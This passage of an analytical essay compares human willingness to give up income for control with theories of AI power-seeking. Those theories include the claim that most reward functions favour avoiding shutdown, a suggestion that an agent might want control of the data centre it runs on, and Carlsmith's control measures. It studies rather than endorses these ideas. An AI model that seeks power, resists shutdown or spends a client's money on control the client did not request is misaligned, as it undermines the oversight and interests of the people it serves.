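The record is clearer for investors who buy large blocks of shares. Dyck and Zingales (2002) made the same price comparison as in the Israeli case for 412 sales in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. On average, control was worth 14 percent of the value of a company's equity, and country averages ranged from −4 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Brazil. A later version of the paper used 393 sales and had the same overall average, according to Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control*.

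The differences between countries suggest that much of the premium reflects money rather than the enjoyment of being in charge. Control was worth less where the law protected small shareholders and courts enforced it. It was also worth less where more people read newspapers, companies complied with tax law and competition was strong. When Dyck and Zingales tested these factors together, newspapers and tax compliance had the strongest links to the premium. Tax inspectors and small shareholders both need to know what a company really earned, and an owner who sells the company's oil cheaply to his own offshore firm cheats them both. Better tax enforcement should make that kind of control less profitable, but it has no obvious reason to make being in charge less enjoyable. The factors overlap too much across the 39 countries to tell which one causes the difference.

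Buyers from countries with weak investor protection also paid more. Dyck and Zingales suggest these buyers are more willing or better able to extract private benefits. A human buyer's premium can therefore reflect what the buyer is prepared to do with control, even if the motive is purely financial.

A buyer could still enjoy being in charge more than these prices imply, because winning a block requires paying only slightly more than the next bidder. If the next bidder values control at 14 and the buyer values it at 30, the price may be close to 14. Block prices therefore mainly reflect benefits that several bidders could enjoy, and Dyck and Zingales acknowledge in the later version that their method might underestimate the value of control for this reason.

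Another way to measure the value of control is to compare share prices at companies with two kinds of shares, one with more votes than the other. The price gap gives the market value of a vote. Most people who buy the shares with more votes will never control the company. They pay for the votes because a bidder in a future takeover fight may need them. An investor can therefore repeatedly give up dividends for votes without any interest in using them.

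The two methods broadly agree but can differ widely for a single country. Dyck and Zingales put the value of control at 65 percent of equity in Brazil and 2 percent in Australia, whereas an earlier study by Tatiana Nenova, based on vote prices, put it at 23 percent in both. The figures are also old, and 14 percent may no longer be a normal price for control, if it ever was. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, looked at deals from 1999 to 2007 and found that private benefits had fallen significantly over time.

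### Lower earnings in self-employment

Barton Hamilton found in 2000 that entrepreneurs effectively give up earnings to be self-employed, and Scott Stern reported in 2004 that scientists also give up pay for more freedom in their work. Both groups have jobs that let them make more of their own decisions, so they may be accepting less money in exchange for control.

*Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023) warns against treating the earnings gap as the value people place on independence. The gap is what remains after researchers account for everything else they can measure, so it also includes any measurement errors. For example, a self-employed plumber who declares only part of his income would appear to be giving up money for independence, as would one who wrongly expected to earn more or who wanted to be home when the children finished school. The unexplained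 control premium has the same weakness.

### Separating the wish to decide from the money

In an experiment, researchers know the payoffs because they set them. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) uses this to separate the instrumental value of a decision right from its intrinsic value. Instrumental value comes from the outcomes the right makes possible, while intrinsic value is what people would pay to hold the right even if the outcomes were equally good without it.

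The participants, mostly students in Zurich, played in pairs. One, called the principal, started with the right to run a project and could pass it to the other, called the agent. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions of it, one slightly better for the principal and the other slightly better for the agent. That person also chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which set the project's percentage chance of success, and paid for the effort. The principal named the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over, without knowing what effort he had chosen.

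In one of the ten games, the principal received 220 points if her preferred version of the project succeeded, 190 if the agent's version succeeded, and 100 if the project failed. Effort was the percentage chance of success, and it cost its square divided by 100 in points. Suppose she would choose an effort of 60 if she kept control, at a cost of 36 points. She would then have a 60 percent chance of 184 points and a 40 percent chance of 64, for an average of 136. If the agent ran his version with an effort of 40, she would pay nothing for effort and also average 136. If she cared only about her average income, she should hand over control to any agent who would put in at least 40. If she instead requires an effort of 60, which would give her an average of 154, she needs 18 extra points to give up control.

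Average income alone isn't a fair test, because one of the two gambles may be riskier and the principal may also care about what the agent gets. So in the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues offered her the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with the same payoffs for another person. They didn't tell her that the lotteries came from her own choices, and they mixed in the lotteries from the other games. For each one, she stated the smallest certain payment she would accept in its place. A random draw then set the payment on offer, so it was in her interest to answer honestly.

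At the minimum effort the principal chose, she found the two gambles equally attractive when one of them came with the right to decide. If that right had no value in itself, she should also have found them equally attractive as plain lotteries. But principals valued the lotteries from handing over control 16.7 percent more on average than those from keeping it. This gap is the amount they gave up to decide for themselves. Because the method takes out the money that control brings, the gap is much closer to a true unexplained control premium than any estimate from the field.

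Of the 69 principals, 83 percent valued control positively on average and 16 percent negatively. The average value was positive in all ten games, and it roughly doubled when the researchers doubled every payoff and cost. These results make the preference harder to dismiss as a quirk that would disappear in a larger deal. But participants earned an average of only 75 Swiss francs for a session of two to three hours, and the effect of doubling such sums is weak evidence of how someone would act with a company at stake.

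The researchers also tested other explanations. Giving up a right might feel like a loss, but people who were especially averse to losses didn't value control more. People might also believe they are luckier when they act for themselves, so the researchers let participants pay to roll the dice that determined their winnings, but 91 percent of the principals would pay nothing. Confusion is harder to rule out in such an elaborate game, although the minimum efforts rose and fell across the games roughly as the payoffs implied they should.

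### Overconfidence and simpler tests

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose between betting that they would answer a quiz question correctly and betting that a partner would answer a different one correctly. The researchers separately asked how likely participants thought each answer was to be right. Given those beliefs, people who wanted only to maximise their expected money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of decisions. Participants did so in 64.9 percent. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of the expected earnings from a bet to stay in control of it.

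The abstract of an earlier version of *The Control Premium* reports that participants were 20 percent more likely to bet on themselves than people with accurate beliefs who wanted only money. Overconfidence explained part of this gap, and only 34 percent of it required a preference for control. A researcher who had not asked participants about their beliefs could easily have overestimated that preference by a factor of three. A researcher studying deal records could make the same mistake if the buyer overrates its own management.

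Freundt and colleagues tried to remove the financial reasons for choosing. They gave each person a series of choices between lotteries until they found two the person liked equally, then asked what the person would pay to choose between those two rather than have someone else choose. This choice had almost no financial value, but in two online experiments with 1,395 people, the average person would still pay 4 to 5 percent of what the decision was worth. Because the two lotteries might not have been exactly equal, the researchers also estimated how much this imprecision could contribute, which was less than 1 percent for people who chose reasonably consistently.

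People varied a lot around the average. About 54 percent would pay to choose, 19 percent would pay nothing, and about 27 percent preferred to have someone else choose. If AI models differ as much as people do, we can't infer much about one model from a result for another.

The three experiments give quite different figures, partly because they measure different things. In the Zurich game, keeping control meant choosing a project, working on it and affecting another person's income. In the quiz, it meant relying on your own knowledge. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, it meant only picking one of two equally good lotteries, and this gave the smallest figure. None of the three figures can be taken as how much people normally give up for control, and none of the experiments involved authority that lasted beyond the session or could help someone gain more later.

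### Do people pay for power or for independence?

People may value making decisions without wanting power over others. If the principals in the Zurich experiment had wanted to impose their will, they should have valued control most when their interests conflicted with the other player's. Bartling and colleagues found the opposite, that principals valued control more when both players wanted similar things. They suggest that people may be more comfortable making a decision that is also good for the other person.

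In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested the motives directly by repeating the experiment in France and Japan in three versions. The agent was a person in the first version, as before, and a computer program in the other two. The second version involved no other person, while in the third the decisions affected the income of a person who had no say.

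Comparing the versions of the experiment isolates three motives. A principal who faces only a program can't be escaping another person's decisions or exercising power over anyone, so whatever she pays must come from a wish to carry out her own decision. Ferreira and colleagues call this self-reliance. Adding a passive person whose income is at stake introduces a second motive, power. Replacing the program with a human decision-maker introduces a third, independence, the wish not to be subject to someone else's choices.

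The 274 principals in the analysis valued control in every version in both countries. Control was worth 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan when the agent was only a program. Adding a person whose income the principals could affect raised this value by 5.9 points in France, too little to distinguish from chance, and lowered it by 9.5 in Japan, which is weak evidence that participants there disliked having power. Independence added nothing in France and may have had a negative value in Japan. Self-reliance was the only motive with a clear positive effect in either country.

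However, the label "self-reliance" may cover more than one thing. It refers to whatever value people still place on control when no other person is in the game, so it would also include the effect of any flaw in the method that makes control look valuable. Comparisons between versions of the game are less exposed to this problem because a flaw common to all versions would cancel out. But each version had only about 40 to 60 principals in each country, so these comparisons could easily miss a modest taste for power.

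Ferreira and colleagues caution against concluding that people don't want power, because their experiment deliberately left out the status and recognition that power brings outside the laboratory. An experiment by Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel, which used a different design, found that people valued independence but not power. But in a 2020 experiment by Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman, cited by Freundt and colleagues, people paid to determine what others received. Whether people value power for its own sake seems to depend on how the experiment offers it to them.

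This complicates any comparison with AI agents. An agent that gave up 10 percent of its income for control would be within the range of these human results, and the experiments mostly detected people's wish to act on their own decisions. A stronger sign of an interest in power would be the agent giving up more income when the decision affected other people or gave the agent more control over later decisions. Ferreira and colleagues' comparison already tests the first in people, and researchers could adapt it for AI systems. Testing the second would require a longer game, in which control won in one round carries over to the next.

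## What it means for an agent to seek power

People in the experiments seem to have paid mainly to carry out their own decisions. The worry about AI agents applies even if they don't care about making decisions for its own sake, because an agent might want control only to help it achieve whatever other goals it has.

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) gave an early version of this argument. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently "unless explicitly counteracted." He also expected self-improving systems to approximate rational economic behaviour, which would make them resemble the profit-seeking buyer of the bottling plant. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general thesis of instrumental convergence and listed five things that many kinds of agents would find useful: survival, unchanged goals, better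 thinking, better technology and more resources. He combined it with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. If both are right, intelligence won't make an agent's goals harmless, but we may be able to predict some of its behaviour without knowing its goals.

Omohundro and Bostrom rarely used the idea of power explicitly, as Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Later researchers did so because most of the items on Bostrom's list increase what an agent can do. To prove anything about power, they needed a definition that didn't depend on one particular goal.

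### Power as average achievable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the agent's world as a *Markov decision process* with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines, perhaps with some randomness, the next state. A *reward function* gives every state a number for how much the agent wants to be there. A discount rate, γ, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, and a very patient agent has a γ close to 1.

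For any one reward function, we can work out the most reward the agent could collect from a given state onwards. Turner and colleagues define power as the average of this figure over many reward functions, with two adjustments:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value from the state − reward in the state itself)

The subtraction removes the reward for being in the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction converts the total over time, which would otherwise grow without limit as the agent became more patient, into a figure per step. An action seeks more power than another if it leads to states with more power on average.

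Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to a single outcome, or right, where it can pick one of three others. It stays permanently in whichever outcome it reaches, and only these final outcomes matter to it. We don't know its goals, so we let the value of each outcome be a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The left side has a power of 1/2, the average value of its one outcome, and the right side has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of its three.

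The agent goes left only if the left outcome is the best of the four, which has a one in four chance. Three quarters of reward functions therefore favour going right.

### What the theorem assumes and proves

This majority doesn't depend on drawing the values evenly. There are 24 ways to assign four different values, say 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, to the four outcomes. The 0.9 lands on the left in six of them and on the right in the other 18.

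Turner and colleagues prove a more general result by swapping values. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the value on the left with one of those on the right makes going right better. Each reward function that favours the left therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so those favouring the left can't outnumber those favouring the right. When they say "most" reward functions favour the wider choice, they mean that for any reward function, at least as many of its reshuffled versions favour the wider choice as favour the narrower one.

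The argument requires that the futures on the right include a copy of the futures on the left, once we relabel the states, and that the agent have no other way of reaching those states. Under these conditions, going right tends to be optimal and tends to give the agent more power. Turner and colleagues prove a related result for agents that maximise only their average reward over an endless future. Such agents tend to end up where more lasting outcomes are available. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes within reach, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

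The theorem covers agents that see the whole state of their world and always act optimally. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks hide some information and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They state that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that agents act optimally and extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that someone could redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the goal.

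Even within the model, the action that leads to more power isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for most of the others it is a longer route to the reward.

### Putting a price on the wider choice

At the fork, going right was free. Suppose it now costs *c*, measured on the same scale as the outcomes. The agent goes right only if the best of the three outcomes there beats the left outcome by more than *c*. The chance that the best of three random values exceeds some number *x* is 1 − *x*³. For the right to win, it must exceed the left value plus *c*, a sum that matters only while it lies between *c* and 1. Adding up the chances over that range gives:

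share favouring the right = ∫ (1 − *x*³) d*x*, from *c* to 1 = 0.75 − *c* + *c*⁴/4

The same calculation works for ten outcomes on the right.

| Price of going right | Share in favour, three outcomes | Share in favour, ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 41% |

With three outcomes, most reward functions justify paying a price up to just above 0.25. More outcomes raise that limit, but in this example it never reaches 0.5. Even an agent certain of finding an outcome worth 1 on the right would have 0.5 left after paying 0.5, and half of the possible values on the left are higher than that.

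The swapping argument fails when the agent must pay to go right, because swapping the values no longer turns every case that favours the left into one that favours the right. Suppose the left outcome is worth 0.5, the best outcome on the right is worth 0.6, and going right costs 0.3. The agent goes left, since going right would net only 0.3. If the two values are swapped, it still goes left, because left is now worth 0.6 and right nets 0.2.

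A one-off loss matters less the longer the agent will enjoy what it gains. If an outcome is worth between 0 and 1 a year and going right means losing 3 once, the loss averages 0.3 a year over ten years but only 0.1 over thirty. With the longer period, the share of agents that favour going right rises from 45 to 65 percent. Turner and colleagues' agents that care only about average reward over an endless future would ignore any one-off loss.

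### Cash also keeps options open

Either cash or control rights can leave an agent with more options. Turner and colleagues give money as their first example of power. Suppose an agent can either buy control of a dairy that can only produce milk or keep the cash, which could buy a warehouse, a patent or a year of computing time. Most reward functions would favour keeping the cash. But if the dairy's board could sell the land, switch to cheese or merge with a rival, while the cash was tied up in a bond, most would favour control.

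So an agent can seek power in this sense without preferring control to income. An agent that hoards cash may be seeking power as much as one that buys board seats, but a search for control premiums would not detect the hoarding agent.

Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) describes an earlier model with the same feature, developed by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015. In it, a superintelligent agent moves resources between regions of the universe. The agent is willing to drain a region it doesn't care about, and prefers to if it can use the resources better elsewhere. It wants resources for what they can achieve, so it would have no lasting preference between a dividend and a vote.

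### Which deal gives more power?

Tarsney asks how far we can compare positions by power when we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. In his model, the agent makes a series of choices, with chance events along the way, until it reaches a final outcome. Its power is the range of probabilities it can give to the possible final outcomes.

Two positions are easy to compare if one lets the agent do everything it could do in the other and something more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the position that lets it do more. Survival comes close to being such a position, since a living agent could usually get the results of being dead by doing nothing. Tarsney proves that practically every agent will choose a position that extends what it can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. Such agents will also give something up or take some risk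 to get there, but how much depends on their goals.

Deals A and B are hard to compare because each gives the agent options that the other doesn't. Deal B comes with control of the board, but A provides 20 more in income, which the agent could use for things that B rules out. The same problem arises whenever an agent really sacrifices income for control. Tarsney also considers ranking positions only by how wide a range of outcomes an agent can bring about, regardless of which outcomes they are. Such rankings cover more cases, but he proves that none can cover every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

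His proof compares two kinds of influence over four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An "easy to please" agent values three outcomes at 1 and the last at 0, so it gets an expected value of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome but only 5/6 from boosting a good one. A "hard to please" agent values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, so it gets 1/3 from ruling out an outcome and 1/2 from boosting its favourite. Among control rights, a veto resembles ruling out an outcome and the right to nominate a chief executive resembles boosting one, so which right gives an agent more power depends on what it wants.

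The agent's goals matter just as much to how much it would give up to go right at the fork. Suppose it wants only one of the four outcomes and is equally likely to want any of them. In 75 percent of cases, it would give up any amount below 1 to go right. If it instead dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the rest, it would give up even a small amount to go right only when the bad outcome is on the left, which happens in 25 percent of cases. The figures of 65 and 45 percent assume that values are spread evenly, and nobody has shown that this is true of AI agents' goals.

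An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. But only one shareholder can hold a board majority, so an agent that wants control rights may have to take power from someone else.

### From useful to pursued

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from random goals, but finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. He proves that in a one-off choice between two actions, an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer one as the other. The 75 percent at the fork comes from the chance to choose again later. Gallow accepts that random desires favour actions that leave more choices for later, and finds that they also favour leaving less to chance and keeping one's desires unchanged. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources or power.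 Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject even the tendency to keep one's desires unchanged, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Control of a board could fit the tendency to favor actions that leave more choices later, since it brings many decisions. But Gallow points out that more options take more effort to consider, and that having more options than others can cause resentment. An agent whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible would gain nothing from buying the dairy first.

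Gallow also criticises Bostrom for inferring what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would have to give up little to acquire wealth and influence. Gallow answers that what counts as little depends on what the agent wants, so the reply already assumes something about its goals. At the fork, *c* measures how much the agent minds paying, so it could differ greatly between two agents who would pay the same amount.

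Thorstad stresses that agents can seek power to different degrees. He hopes to receive his salary every month, but he doesn't want to rule the world. Similarly, an agent that will give up 0.1 for more options may refuse to give up 0.3.

He also questions what it means to count options. Suppose designers replace an agent's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states where the agent just counts sheep forever. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make agents safe simply by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would treat all those states as roughly the same, then the number of states isn't much evidence about shutdown either.

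The same problem affects the fork. If we divide the left outcome into four versions and let their values vary independently, the left has four outcomes and the right has three, so 57 percent of reward functions now favour going left. Control of a company could count as one option or as thousands, depending on whether we list every product and site separately, so a count that favours control may reflect how we described the company.

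Thorstad also objects to the reshuffling of goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and swapping the values he places on the two outcomes would make him a robber. It doesn't follow that he could easily have become one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI system's goals at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but suspect it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their model doesn't include training, so it can't show whether they're right. Thorstad's objection does mean we can't treat 75 percent, or 65, as the probability that a trained agent will seek power.

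### Carlsmith's reply: motives, options and incentives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had earlier used instrumental convergence to argue that power-seeking AI could be catastrophic, concedes part of this. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he writes that he had left the idea "too amorphous". An agent may have some reason to seek power but stronger reasons not to, so he sets out what would have to be true for it to seek power in ways its designers didn't intend.

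The agent must be able to make plans, act on them consistently, and consider plans that involve gaining power. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to gain the power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from extra computing power, even if it could steal some. Carlsmith expects many AI agents to meet these conditions, or come close, because companies want systems that can run a business or carry out a week-long project. His examples of tasks with a fairly long horizon include managing someone's retirement portfolio, which is close to the job of the agent choosing between A and B.

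He is less sure whether the incentives favour seeking power. He compares the agent's best plan for gaining power with its best alternative, using four factors: how satisfied it would be with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it fears failure. In his example, an employee could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has an even chance of success, but would have to spend the rest of her life on the run.

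Some invented scores show how the factors interact, though Carlsmith gives no formula. Suppose she values her present life at 10, a life on the run with the money at 60, and getting caught at −80. Her dislike of lying and stealing takes 20 off the value of success. With a 50 percent chance of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × (60 − 20) − 0.5 × 80 = −20, which is less than 10, so she stays in her job. If her chance of success were 95 percent and her motives were unchanged, the theft would be worth 34, and she would steal the money.

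This helps to explain why arguments about superintelligence often sound more certain than Gallow's or Thorstad's analysis supports. Carlsmith says the classic argument concerns an AI system that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such a system has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, so it would try even if it only slightly preferred having taken over to its best alternative. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion from his own model, in which near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. But in a world like today's, where many parties hold power and seeking it is risky, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI agents will do.

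A single board majority is far from absolute power, but getting it involves few of the risks that hold back Carlsmith's employee. An agent that picks deal B doesn't have to hack anything or evade capture, and if the purchase disappoints, it has only lost some income. It might still reject B because the 20 is valuable to its own goals, or because it is reluctant to spend a client's money on something the client didn't ask for. A developer could train the agent to be more reluctant, which is an example of what Carlsmith calls *motivation control*, or shaping what an agent wants. A client could insist on approving any purchase that comes with votes, which is an example of *option control*, or shaping what an agent can do. Either measure could keep the agent from choosing B even if control would serve its goals.

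## When giving up income for control serves an agent's goals

An agent that doesn't value control for its own sake may still have good reason to give up income for it. A power-seeking agent should do so in some deals, mainly when it doubts that money will buy the control later, but it has no general reason to do so in deal after deal. This conclusion comes from applying standard economics to deals A and B with invented numbers. None of the works used in the argument reaches it, and no published work appears to have derived when an AI agent would have good reason to make this trade.

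### If money can always buy control later

Fisher (1930), in *The Theory of Interest*, imagines someone whose land would suit farming, forestry or mining. As a farm it would earn $450 a year forever. As a mine it would earn $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until it ran out. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the farm's income is worth $9,000 today, the forest's $8,820 and the mine's $9,110. Even an owner who wants a steady income does better to dig the mine and lend out most of the early earnings, because the repayments and interest then give him $455.50 a year forever, compared with $450 from the farm. An owner who would rather wait for his money should choose the mine too, and lend out more.

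The best investment therefore does not depend on what the owner wants. If the interest rate fell to 4 percent, the forest would be worth the most, and both owners should plant trees.

Fisher's argument is about when income arrives, but it extends to control if an agent can buy and sell control as easily as the landowner borrows and lends. If there is a market for control over every future decision, and nobody can take away what the agent owns, the agent should pick the deal with the higher market value and buy what it wants afterwards, whether it wants to make paperclips, protect a forest or run a dairy. It should pick deal A if the votes in deal B would sell for less than 20. If they would sell for 25, even an agent with no use for votes should take B and sell them.

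Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, similarly considers an AI system that needs zinc to make paperclips. The system will achieve more of its final goal, whatever that is, if it acquires zinc as cheaply as possible, so Thompson suggests that economising may itself be a case of instrumental convergence. On this view, an agent that wants power has as much reason to avoid overpaying for votes as it has to avoid overpaying for zinc.

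Fisher called his own assumption of free borrowing "a violent one", and a market for every future decision is a much stronger assumption.

### When the chance to buy may disappear

Deal A still brings 100 in income, and deal B brings 80 and control of the board. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a question will come up that the company's contracts leave open, such as what to do with a piece of its land. The agent would give up 200 in income to decide that question. If it has taken deal A, it may still be able to buy control then for 60. If the question never comes up, control turns out to be useless.

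When the agent is certain to find a seller, deal A is worth 135 (100 plus a 25 percent chance of a net gain of 140) and deal B is worth 130 (80 plus a 25 percent chance of 200). The agent should take the cash in deal A. Getting the votes in advance through deal B costs 20 and only spares the agent a 25 percent chance of paying 60 for them later, which is worth 15.

Now suppose the agent has only a 50 percent chance of finding a seller. Having the votes in advance still saves it 60 if there would have been a seller, but if there wouldn't have been one, it saves the whole 200. In general:

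value of control now = *p* × [*q* × *M* + (1 − *q*) × *W*]

Here *p* is the chance that the question comes up, *q* is the chance that someone will sell control then, *M* is the price they would charge, and *W* is what the decision is worth to the agent. With *q* at 0.5, control is worth 0.25 × (30 + 100) = 32.5, so the agent should take deal B. The two deals are equally good when *q* is about 0.86, so a one in seven chance of finding no seller is enough to justify giving up a fifth of the income.

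If the 200 is profit from selling the land, an observer can explain the whole premium of 20 by the money the agent expects from control. If the agent wants the land for some other goal, the only money it expects from control is the 7.5 it saves on average by not having to buy the votes later, which leaves an unexplained control premium of 12.5.

The later price also matters. Paying 20 now for votes that the agent will need one time in four is like paying 80 each time it needs them, so if the later price is above 80, the agent should buy now even if it is sure to find a seller later. A seller who can see how much the agent needs the votes may well ask for more than 60. If the votes are worth nothing to the seller and the two split the gain equally, the price will be 100, and having control in advance is worth 25. This is the same hold-up problem that made the bottling plant valuable to the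 drinks maker.

### When cash is less secure than votes

Suppose the agent is again sure to find a seller at 60, but there is a 30 percent chance that it will lose its cash before the question comes up, perhaps because a court freezes its account. Its votes are safe. An agent that took deal A could then buy control only 70 percent of the time, so having control in advance is worth 0.25 × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 200) = 25.5. The expected cost of giving up 20 in income falls to 14, because the agent would have kept that money only 70 percent of the time. Taking control is now clearly better, even though someone is always willing to sell it.

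The result depends on the votes being safer than the cash. If the agent had a 30 percent chance of losing the votes and its cash was safe, control would be worth only 10.5 and would cost 20. If there were instead a 30 percent chance of a single event taking both, control would be worth 10.5 and cost 14, so the agent should still prefer cash, and a general fear of losing everything would give it no reason to buy votes.

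It isn't obvious whether income or control is safer for an AI agent to hold. Someone else can usually close the agent's account, but a client can also withdraw the agent's authority to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that shutting off an agent's access to computing power ends the agent. Votes in a dairy company wouldn't protect it from that, but control of the data centre it runs on might. This leaves aside whether the law would let an AI agent own anything.

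### Four premises

These examples suggest an argument that a power-seeking agent would regularly give up income for control. It needs four premises:

1. The agent's goals reach beyond the deal, so it still cares about decisions that come up later.
2. Money may not buy control over those decisions when the agent needs it, or may buy it only at a high price.
3. The agent expects to gain more from having control early than it loses in income, including whatever that income would have earned.
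4. All of this is true of many unrelated assets.

An agent could meet the first three conditions for a few assets and treat every other asset as a source of income. It would still be seeking power, but it wouldn't regularly prefer control to income.

### Goals that end soon or need little

Control is worth nothing to the agent if it cares only about the next five years and the question about the land won't come up for ten. Training agents to be short-sighted would therefore remove much of their reason to buy votes, but it would make them worse at jobs such as managing a pension.

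Thompson expects very advanced AI systems to be patient, because they can be backed up and have no natural lifespan. This is less clear for an agent whose developer will replace it within a year. Such an agent would have reason to plan for later decisions only if it cares about what happens after it is gone, or expects a successor with similar goals.

Patience can also make an agent give up income for a reason other than wanting more control. In one of Thompson's models, a very powerful AI system can take everything people produce, but they respond by moving part of their production to a rival system's territory. Suppose that taking everything brings in 100 this year and 10 in every later year, while taking a smaller share brings in 40 every year. The smaller share is better if the system values next year's income at least two thirds as much as this year's. Someone who saw only the first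 year's accounts would see the system give up 60, but it does so to earn more later.

An agent with limited goals may still give up income for control. If it needs only enough money to pay a pension, it has little use for control over dairies and data centres, but it may also have little use for extra income. Suppose the pension requires 70 a year and deals A and B both cover it. The additional 20 from A is then worth nothing to this agent. If the board might one day threaten the 70, even a small chance of preventing that would be reason enough to choose B. A limited goal reduces the income an agent will give up for control only if it lowers the value of control more than the value of the income.

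### What money can't buy later

Economists have debated a similar question about companies and their owners. Milton Friedman argued that a company should make as much money as it lawfully can and let its shareholders spend the money on their own causes. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept this for charity, since shareholders can give away a dividend as easily as the company can. They reject it where making the money does harm that shareholders can't undo. They doubt, for example, that shareholders can always find a project that reverses the effects of drilling for oil.

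In their model, a shareholder voting on company policy gives some weight to the harm it would do to others. Suppose a dirty factory earns 100 and does 50 of damage, while a clean one earns 80 and does none. A shareholder who gives the damage more than 40 percent as much weight as profit has reason to vote for the clean factory. But if someone could repair all the damage for 15, running the dirty factory and paying for the repair would be better. Felling an old forest can't be repaired this way, so an agent that wants to preserve one has a reason to buy control of the timber company before the felling starts.

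Some things require permission as well as money. *How to Count AIs* cites private investments open only to approved investors, licences to operate heavy machinery, and the right to use a trademark. An agent that expects a rule change to shut it out may want to buy before the change, if it also expects existing owners to be exempt.

More generally, control can become hard to buy because it can strengthen its holder in later negotiations. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory between them. A state with more territory today has better odds of winning a war tomorrow, so a state that gives up territory is in a weaker position in the next round. Fearon proves that peaceful deals are still possible if the states can divide territory as finely as they like and the odds of winning change smoothly as territory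 changes hands. One state then gives up land a little at a time. The more the states care about the future, the smaller each concession is.

War becomes possible when a small piece of land brings a sudden advantage, such as a foothold on the far side of a river. The state that gains it can't credibly promise not to demand more, so the other state may prefer to fight while its odds are still good.

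Control of a company can jump in a similar way. A buyer who goes from 49 to 51 percent of the votes gains little income but may gain the whole board. A remaining shareholder who expects the buyer to use the board against him has good reason not to sell those last votes. That would make control hardest to buy where it leads to more control, which is also where a power-seeking agent should want it most. But shareholders, unlike the states in Fearon's model, have courts to protect them. A shareholder who sells his entire stake also no longer has a reason to care what the buyer does with the company.

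Binding promises would reduce the need to buy control early. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which people reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them required a shift in political power. In the land example, the agent could take deal A and pay a shareholder for a binding promise to sell the votes for 60 if the question comes up. With a seller guaranteed, deal A would be worth 135 minus the cost of the promise, so it would be better than deal B if the promise cost less than 5. It is harder to excuse an agent that pays far more for control when such promises are cheap and reliable.

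Expectations about *q* can also be self-fulfilling. If many agents believe that control will soon be hard to buy, they will buy early and refuse to sell, which will make it hard to buy. Each agent may be giving up income only because the others are.

### The cost of compounding

An agent that earns less has less to reinvest. Suppose one agent starts with 100 and accepts a return of 5 percent a year in exchange for control, while another starts with the same amount and earns 8 percent. After 20 years the first has 265 and the second has 466, so the first is 43 percent poorer. If it had instead given up 20 at the start and then earned 8 percent, it would be only 20 percent poorer.

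The second agent could now spend 201 on control and still have as much money as the first. The early purchases were worthwhile only if the control has since earned or achieved a great deal, or if it is now unavailable or far more expensive.

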